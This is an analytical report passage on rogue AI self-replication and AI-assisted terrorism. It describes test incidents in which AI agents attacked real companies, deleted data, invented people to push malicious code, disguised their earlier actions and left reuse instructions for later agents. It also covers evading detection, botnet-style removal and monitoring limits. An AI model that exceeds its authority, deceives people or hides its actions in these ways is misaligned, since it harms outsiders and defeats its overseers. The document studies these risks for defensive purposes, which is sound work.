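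Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target, downloaded users' data and deleted records. An early version of Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task. In the remaining case, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing*, an internal research model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it identified the system as unrelated to the exercise.

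In July, Anthropic attributed the attacks mainly to operational failure, because the models had written that they were in a simulation. It revised this view in September, after researchers reran Mythos 5 from various points in the incident with clearer signs that the internet was real. The model more often acknowledged that it might do real harm, but it mostly continued, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The internal model may have stopped by chance, since it continued the attack in most reruns.

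Anthropic now blames the incident on biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue, and recklessness, a willingness to do harm in the narrow pursuit of a task. The company found no evidence that the agents had goals beyond the assigned task, coordinated with each other or tried to hide what they had done. In a simulated version of the incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1.

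Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) had a separate incident between 25 and 28 July. AISI's *Incident Report* says staff had deliberately given agents internet access and switched off the developers' cyber filters. In 10 of 122 runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Two came from a single run of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and the other 17 from Mythos 5, which implies that Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions in nine of its 43 runs.

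In the most serious case, an agent submitted malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to persuade the maintainer to accept it. When somebody challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no resulting harm. Another agent left public messages with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and followed them. Anthropic's finding of no concealment and no coordination therefore does not apply to this incident.

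According to AISI, the agents were trying to solve the exercise and deceived people as a by-product. A faulty prompt made the task look impossible in some runs, and nobody had told the agents to leave outsiders alone. But the same behaviour appeared in runs where the agent had what it needed to solve the task properly. AISI could not say to what extent the agents believed the situation was fictional.

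Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, called the attacks "entirely unsurprising" given the open internet and the missing filters. He has a point, and companies do not sell these models under such conditions. But a terrorist or a careless hobbyist would run an open-weight model under similar conditions if its safeguards were removed. Not all newer models are improving. In September, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks of this type in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models.

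### Recklessness, survival and killing

A reckless agent does harm while trying to finish a task. If it also aimed to survive, it should try to hide, move or copy itself when the task ended or someone tried to stop it. Neither Anthropic nor AISI reports a model doing this, and some of the Claude models did nearly the opposite by trying to end the exercise early. OpenAI's models did break out of their test environment, but Axios reports that an agent entered an outside system because that system held information about the benchmark the agent was trying to solve.

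An agent that aimed to kill would also choose different targets. Mythos 5 picked a software repository because it seemed a useful route to the secret, and nothing in the reports suggests that injuring people would have helped it.

These distinctions become less reassuring as tasks get longer. An agent given a two-day exercise has little use for a copy of itself, but one told to keep a business running for years might copy itself as an ordinary precaution. If it is also reckless, it may do so even when a rule forbids it. Recklessness could then lead to the behaviour in the second premise without a separate drive to survive.

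Carelessness by an AI agent is a much less likely route to deliberate mass killing, though it can cause expensive accidents. Bollinger and colleagues cite a coding agent at Amazon's cloud business that was assigned a routine bug fix in December 2025 and deleted and rebuilt a live system, causing a 13-hour outage. A similar mistake at a hospital or a power company could cause deaths. But a biological attack takes months of work towards one purpose, and an agent is unlikely to complete all of that work as a side effect of another task.

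A reckless agent could more plausibly contribute to a massacre by selling help to the attackers. In the Rogue Replication Timeline, rogue AIs find work through a dark-web marketplace called the Black Box. An agent that needs money and doesn't screen its customers might sell stolen access or attack plans to terrorists. The 70% of copies whose only goal is income could therefore be more useful to terrorists than the 3% whose goal is destruction. However, a terrorist who can download the same open-weight model has little reason to hire a rogue copy. A rogue agent would add something only if it had a stronger model, stolen computers or other resources that the terrorist lacked.

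### Costs, competition and selection

Running a large population of copies is expensive. At the $1 to $2 an hour that Air and colleagues estimate for a machine able to run one of the smaller models, 100,000 copies would cost $2.4–4.8 million a day, or roughly $0.9–1.8 billion a year. The 3,000 destructive copies would cost $72,000 to $144,000 a day and would earn no money unless they used extortion. Stolen computers would avoid these costs, and even on rented machines, ten copies would cost only $240 to $480 a day. Cost is therefore a good reason to doubt the timeline's numbers, but a weaker reason to doubt that a few copies could work for a dangerous customer.

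Rogue agents would struggle to cover these costs through legal work, because customers can hire the same model, or a better one, from a company that offers support and obeys the law. The agents would have an advantage mainly in work that companies refuse to do. That pushes them towards crime, which brings in money but also gives victims and police a reason to look for them.

Replicating agents would be easier to find if they relied on commercial AI services. Bollinger and colleagues expect traffic to those services, along with bills and purchases of computing power, to leave traces at a small number of cloud providers. An agent that runs entirely on local machines leaves far fewer traces outside those machines.

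Defenders also have more computers and stronger models. In the timeline, rogue systems in 2026 remain well behind those of the leading companies, which help governments suppress them. That lead narrows in 2027, when the leaked Agent-2 replaces most of the older rogue systems. That October, Agent-4, the most advanced AI, escapes and copies itself. Even while defenders are ahead, their better models help only on computers they can reach, and searching across many countries and owners may be slow. The governments in the timeline focus on the most harmful copies and leave many of the others running.

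The most fundamental objection is that present models have no stable motive. Their aims come largely from their instructions, and an agent usually has nothing left to do once its task is over. But selection could make persistence typical even if no copy ever acquires a wish to survive. Suppose 1,000 copies get loose, and 990 of them finish their tasks and stop. The other ten, because of an odd instruction or a fault, keep copying themselves and double in number every two weeks. After 20 weeks there are 10,240 copies, all descended from those ten.

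*Evolutionary AI Control* (2026) argues that developers should prepare to control populations of AI agents that reproduce, pass on their traits and undergo selection. It includes deliberately released agents among the threats, and says the timing of any such evolution is uncertain. Selection requires inherited differences, and exact copies of the same weights and instructions have none. Differences could arise if agents rewrote their instructions, left notes for their successors or retrained themselves. The copies would also have to survive long enough for those differences to matter, so selection can't save a population that defenders are removing faster than it grows.

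Selection would also tend to favour quiet copies over destructive ones. Defenders are more likely to notice and remove a copy that attacks a power station, while one that earns a little money unnoticed leaves more descendants. In the timeline, this keeps the destructive share small, though it never reaches zero because other copies keep turning destructive. This pressure works only on behaviour that defenders can see, so it would not remove a copy that behaved like the harmless ones until the day it attacked.

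## What limits spread and damage

An attack succeeds only if every step succeeds, so blocking one step can be enough to stop it. But each defence acts on only some of the steps and misses at least one version of the scenario.

| Defence | Link it acts on | Main thing it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Model safeguards and account monitoring | Obtaining a capable AI system and getting real help from it | Open-weight models that people run themselves |
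| Care in releasing weights | Obtaining a capable AI system | Models that are already public |
| Customer checks by computing providers | Keeping copies running | Worms on stolen computers |
| Patching, network separation and removal | Keeping copies running and reaching more victims | Drone and biological plots that use rented computers |
| Screening of biological orders | Turning advice into a weapon | Cyberattacks and drones |
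| Ordinary counterterrorism | Intent, attempts and materials | A rogue AI with no human accomplices |

### Safeguards, accounts and released weights

A company that runs its own model can refuse a request, monitor a customer's activity over time and close the account. GAO's auditors found that refusals alone were a weak barrier on all four platforms they tested. Monitoring has a better record. Anthropic discovered the 2025 espionage campaign even though the attackers had split it into tasks that each looked legitimate.

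Monitoring also gets stronger as an attacker runs more copies, because a hundred related accounts form a pattern that one account does not.

Safeguards cover some subjects much better than others. In Tech Against Terrorism's pilot, models complied with about two-thirds of requests about operational security, planning by agents and autonomous operations, the subjects most relevant to someone running many copies. An analysis in Breaking Defense proposes that developers hire terrorism experts and give conventional attacks about as much attention as chemical and biological ones. It adds that this would serve developers' own interests, since a major attack could lead to compulsory data collection and restrictions on distributing models.

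Developers can also train open-weight models to refuse harmful requests well. Falcon3, an open-weight family from Abu Dhabi, ranked alongside Claude as the safest in the pilot. But users can remove this training's effects, so developers can provide more lasting protection through their choice of training data and their decision whether to release the weights.

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested one such choice by removing text about biological threats from the training data of models with 6.9 billion parameters. The models then resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on that kind of text, over ten times better than models with safeguards added after training. They could still reason about and use dangerous information that somebody supplied. Filtering is probably harder to apply to hacking, because hacking overlaps heavily with ordinary programming.

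Testing before release gives other defenders some warning. On 23 July 2026, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), published a joint assessment of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Moonshot was due to publish the model's weights four days later. Kimi K3 reached step 17 of a 32-step simulated attack on average, compared with step 28.5 for the best American models, and its safeguards did not stop it from trying to develop exploits.

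### Checks on people who rent computers

Cloud companies can ask customers who they are and what they want the machines for. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed requiring American providers to verify the identity of foreign customers, much as banks do.

There is a little evidence that such checks hinder an AI acting alone. Black and colleagues found in 2025 that models could rent machines but struggled to pass identity checks. But those models were much weaker than today's, and a terrorist who rents the machines himself can show real identification. Checks also limit very large populations better than small ones. A customer with ten machines looks like any small software company, while one who suddenly wants 10,000, at $240,000 or more a day, should attract questions.

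If investigators learn that one rented machine belongs to a plot, the provider can also use its records to find and shut down everything else on the account. These records don't help against a worm running on hacked computers, because any accounts involved belong to the victims.

### Patching and separating networks

An adaptive AI worm would make slow patching more dangerous. Guan and colleagues point out that organisations had months to install the patch that would have protected them from WannaCry and NotPetya, but a worm that exploits flaws described in newly published warnings could leave them only days.

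They recommend isolating parts of a network from one another and using "zero trust" more widely, in which a system checks every request, even one from inside the network. They also suggest adapting the worm's methods to find and fix weaknesses.

Defenders can shrink a worm's population without patching every machine. Suppose each copy would otherwise produce an average of 3.5 successors before somebody removed it. If the worm picks its targets at random and defenders secure more than about 71% of the usable machines (1 − 1/3.5), each copy produces fewer than one successor on average, and the population shrinks. Epidemiologists use the same calculation for vaccination. An adaptive worm makes that share harder to reach, because a machine is secure only if the worm can find no weakness in it.

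Dividing a network into unconnected groups limits how many machines a worm can infect. If Guan and colleagues had split their 33 machines into three such groups of 11, a worm that started in one group could have infected at most 11. Real organisations can't separate their machines this completely because their staff need shared systems.

*Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (Pazzanese, 2026) reports that AI agents built by four leading developers also got into hundreds of real American and Australian systems this year, some of them run by governments. This is better evidence about ordinary security than a laboratory test, although these were some of the strongest models in existence.

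AI also helps repair software. In the final of a 2025 contest run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, AI systems found 54 planted software flaws and patched 43 of them, at an average cost of about $152 per task. That is close to the $168 it cost to compromise AISI's test network with GPT-6.2 Astra. The cost of writing a patch can be spread over millions of users, because a developer only has to write it once, but each user still has to install it.

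### Botnet takedowns as a test of removal

The best real-world evidence on removing a distributed population comes from botnets, which are networks of infected computers that criminals control remotely.

| Botnet | When defenders acted | What they removed | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conficker | From early 2009, within months of its appearance | The attackers' control | Nearly a million machines still infected six years later |
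| ZeroAccess | July 2013 | About 500,000 of 1.9 million machines | A much smaller version resumed fraud in January 2015 |
| GameOver Zeus | June 2014, nearly three years after it appeared | Control of nearly all machines at once, but only 31% of infections in six weeks | A new version appeared in July 2014 |
| TrickBot | October 2020 | 94% of its critical servers within about a week | The criminals kept operating until 2022 |
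| Emotet | January 2021 | Its servers, and then the malware itself through a police update in April | Criminals rebuilt it in November 2021 |

Most of these operations worked by taking over the channels the criminals used to send orders. Defenders redirected infected machines to their own servers, which made the malware harmless. This can happen almost overnight, but removing the malware from the machines takes much longer. The US Justice Department reported that GameOver Zeus infections fell 31% in six weeks, or slightly under 1% a day.

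That rate would hardly slow an AI worm whose population doubled every two days, since defenders would have to remove more than about 35% of copies a day to make the population shrink. If the worm depended on one central server for its orders or its model, defenders could disable the worm through that server, as they did with the botnets. If it carried its own model and needed no orders, they would still have to remove it from infected machines, which is slower.

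The Conficker worm is the most discouraging precedent for clean-up. *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015) examined six years of data on infected machines and found that national clean-up campaigns had no visible effect. Infections disappeared more slowly than people replaced computers running Windows XP.

However, Conficker's remaining victims had little reason to remove it, because its makers had abandoned it. A capable AI model would take over an expensive GPU that somebody is paying for and probably wants to use. Many such machines also have professional administrators, so removal would probably be much faster than 1% a day, though nobody has measured it. Defenders would lose most of these advantages if small models became able to spread across household devices.

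Emotet and GameOver Zeus came back because people with the code, the skills and a motive were still free. Terrorists could likewise relaunch a worm until the police caught them. A rogue AI has no such people behind it, so removing every copy would end the outbreak, but one missed copy could restart it.

### The signs a replicating AI would leave

Air and colleagues found that each replication took 30 to 60 minutes, while the median organisation takes 10 days to detect an intruder, according to the security company Mandiant. If the chance of detection is the same every day and defenders remove each copy as soon as they detect it, a 10-day median means they remove about 7% of copies a day, which is also far below 35%.

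The agents left no fixed signature, because they moved the files and set up the copies differently from run to run. A detector would have to rely on general signs, such as large transfers, which ordinary AI work also produces. Suppose 100 of a million GPU servers are infected, and a detector catches 90% of the infections but wrongly flags 1% of clean servers. It would flag about 10,000 clean servers and 90 infected ones. Defenders would need a second, more precise check before they disconnected anything.

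Bollinger and colleagues studied how much outsiders could detect from public data. They interviewed 14 experts and listed 12 traces that an uncontrolled AI might leave, each rated for how feasible it is to monitor and how much it would reveal.

The experts prioritise three kinds of monitoring. One collects conversations that users have published, and an observatory has already documented hundreds of incidents of worrying AI behaviour this way. Another looks for unexpected connections between computers, especially traffic to the few cloud companies that run the most capable models. The third compares what an AI tells its operators with what it does. The experts also suggest watching for agents that do far more than a task requires, or that use state-level skill for a trivial aim. They put less faith in round-the-clock activity as a warning sign because it is easy to imitate.

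The ratings are less encouraging for the terrorism scenario. Replication across infrastructure would be a highly informative sign, but Bollinger and colleagues rate the feasibility of detecting it from public data as low, rising to high if regulators can see providers' records. A terrorist has no reason to publish his conversations, and a worm with its own model doesn't need a commercial AI service. The proposal is better suited to cases where an organisation's legitimately deployed AI goes beyond its role, which Bollinger and colleagues consider the nearer-term priority.

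They want an international monitoring body that is independent of AI developers and initially funded by philanthropy. They concede that public data can't reveal loss of control in real time or with high confidence, and that they have no confirmed incidents on which to test their methods. Their call for cloud companies to share data with independent monitors looks like their most useful proposal for catching replicating agents, because it would give monitors records that outsiders lack.

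### Biological orders and ordinary policing

Companies that make DNA to order can compare each requested sequence with a list of dangerous organisms and check who the customer is, but existing screening is patchy. In a test coordinated with the FBI and made public in 2024, MIT researchers obtained fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 36 of 38 companies.

In 2025, a team led by Microsoft reported in *Science* that some AI-designed proteins could evade the software used to screen DNA orders. The team worked with screening companies on a fix before publishing, and the updated software flagged about 97% of the designs most likely to work.

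Screening could prevent many deaths because it applies no matter how many AI copies helped with the design. In Righetti's model with both AI coaches, expected deaths are 14,000 a year. If better screening stopped half of the attempts that would otherwise succeed, that figure would fall to 7,000.

Ordinary counterterrorism covers more kinds of attack than any technical defence. Europol counted 58 terrorist attacks in the European Union in 2024: 34 completed, 5 failed and 19 foiled by police. The count leaves out undiscovered plots and people deterred by the risk of prison, but it suggests that police stop a substantial share of attackers. They can do so without knowing which AI model a suspect used.

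AI may make it harder for investigators to get information from members of a terrorist group, one of their best methods, because a group that replaces accomplices with software has fewer people who might talk. Attackers still have to buy materials, travel and choose targets. CSIS also expects AI to strengthen counterterrorism tools. Software can search seized files or translate intercepted messages much faster than a small team of analysts.

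### How company rules have treated self-replication

Anthropic and OpenAI once treated self-replication as a reason for stronger precautions, but both later downgraded it. Anthropic's original Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, listed it as a trigger for ASL-3, a stricter level of security and protection against misuse. Version 2.0, from October 2024, made it a "checkpoint" instead. If a model reached the checkpoint, Anthropic would evaluate it further and speed up work on stronger safeguards, but ASL-3 would not apply automatically. According to Air and colleagues, version 3.0, from 2026, removed replication from the ASL-3 capability thresholds.

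In April 2025, version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework moved it from a tracked category to a research category, so it no longer held up releases. OpenAI reserved the tracked categories for risks it considered plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either sudden or irreversible. Research categories covered possible severe harms that did not yet meet all these criteria.

The change is defensible because copying a model does no harm by itself, and a company that already tests for hacking and biological skills is testing the abilities that would make the copies dangerous. OpenAI's definition took this reasoning far, covering only severe harm that a replicating system could do without the skills in the tracked categories. Hacking is one of those skills, and without it a system has few ways to cause such harm.

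METR made the opposing case in *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (2024). It found no decisive barrier to a large population of rogue agents and thought the authorities might struggle to shut it down. Testing each skill separately can miss the danger of combining them. A model might stay below the threshold for hacking and still be able to break into weakly protected machines, copy itself and earn enough money to keep running. Replication ability has also risen quickly since the companies first downgraded it, as tests of successive Claude models showed.

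Restoring the old triggers would do little directly against terrorists, because the models that copied their own weights in these experiments were open-weight models from other companies. But closed models tend to gain new abilities some months before open-weight ones. If companies regularly published replication results for their strongest models, even without making releases depend on the results, others would have some warning of what anyone might soon be able to download.

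### What governments test

US policy concentrates on the same few dangers. An executive order of 2 June 2026 gave federal agencies until 1 August to adopt a voluntary system for reviewing advanced models before release. It also ordered a classified process for measuring models' hacking abilities. CAISI's testing agreements with the major developers cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. As of July, there appeared to be no plan to measure systematically how models respond to requests for help with terrorism, so these tests could all miss requests about vehicle bombs or shootings.

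By December it was still hard to tell whether that had changed. *OpenAI Agents’ Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the White House announced its framework in August but decided not to release it. According to The Information, the administration was still refusing to give details in early November. Secrecy can stop developers from training models to pass a known test, but it also prevents outsiders from checking whether the tests cover the right things.

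GAO's covert test, published on 18 November, examined terrorist misuse directly, but it was a one-off audit of four products. Juelich wrote on 2 December that the US government was only slowly recognising the risk.

The US government has shown that it can act quickly against a closed model. According to an October analysis by Lawfare, the Commerce Department used export controls on 12 June to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. The order worked because one company controlled access. For an open-weight model, officials would have to act before release, and the developer might be in another country.

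### The Belfer Center's pre-mortem

In a pre-mortem, people imagine that a disaster has already happened and ask what caused it. On 15 October 2026, the Belfer Center published a pre-mortem on AI-enabled terrorism by Stephen Casper, Antonia Juelich and others. They examine how mistakes by AI developers, distributors and governments could contribute to the first major cyber, biological or chemical attack that AI makes possible. They end with two hypothetical scenarios and nine falsifiable predictions about how such an attack may occur.

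This approach spreads responsibility among several parties. A developer might release a model with weak safeguards, a distributor might host a version with none, and a government might fail to test either. Fixing any one of these failures could prevent the attack, which is a reason not to leave prevention to the developer alone.

Casper told Pazzanese that the study counts an event as major if it causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Some AI laws use similar thresholds. A terrorist worm as costly as WannaCry would be near the financial threshold even if it killed nobody. Casper said that the work aimed to help prevent a first attack or, failing that, to speed up an informed response to prevent a second, and that the recent breaches by AI agents had not prompted it.

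In the same interview, he said the harm from such an event will probably come through biology, chemistry or hacking, the areas that companies and government institutes worry about most. He also said the attackers will probably use either an open-weight model or a leading closed model with poor safeguards.

The forecast about models is likely to be right, but it rules out very little, because if a closed model helps to cause a massacre, people will conclude afterwards that its safeguards were poor. Predicting whether the model will be open or closed would be more informative, because the two need different defences.

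The study's forecast about methods is easier to doubt. A power-law curve fitted to attacks between 1968 and 2006 gives a rate of about two attacks a year with at least 50 deaths. Nearly all mass-casualty attacks used conventional weapons, and terrorists are already asking chatbots about explosives. The first attack to pass the study's threshold with real help from AI could therefore be a bombing, which would fall outside both the study's predictions and most current government tests.
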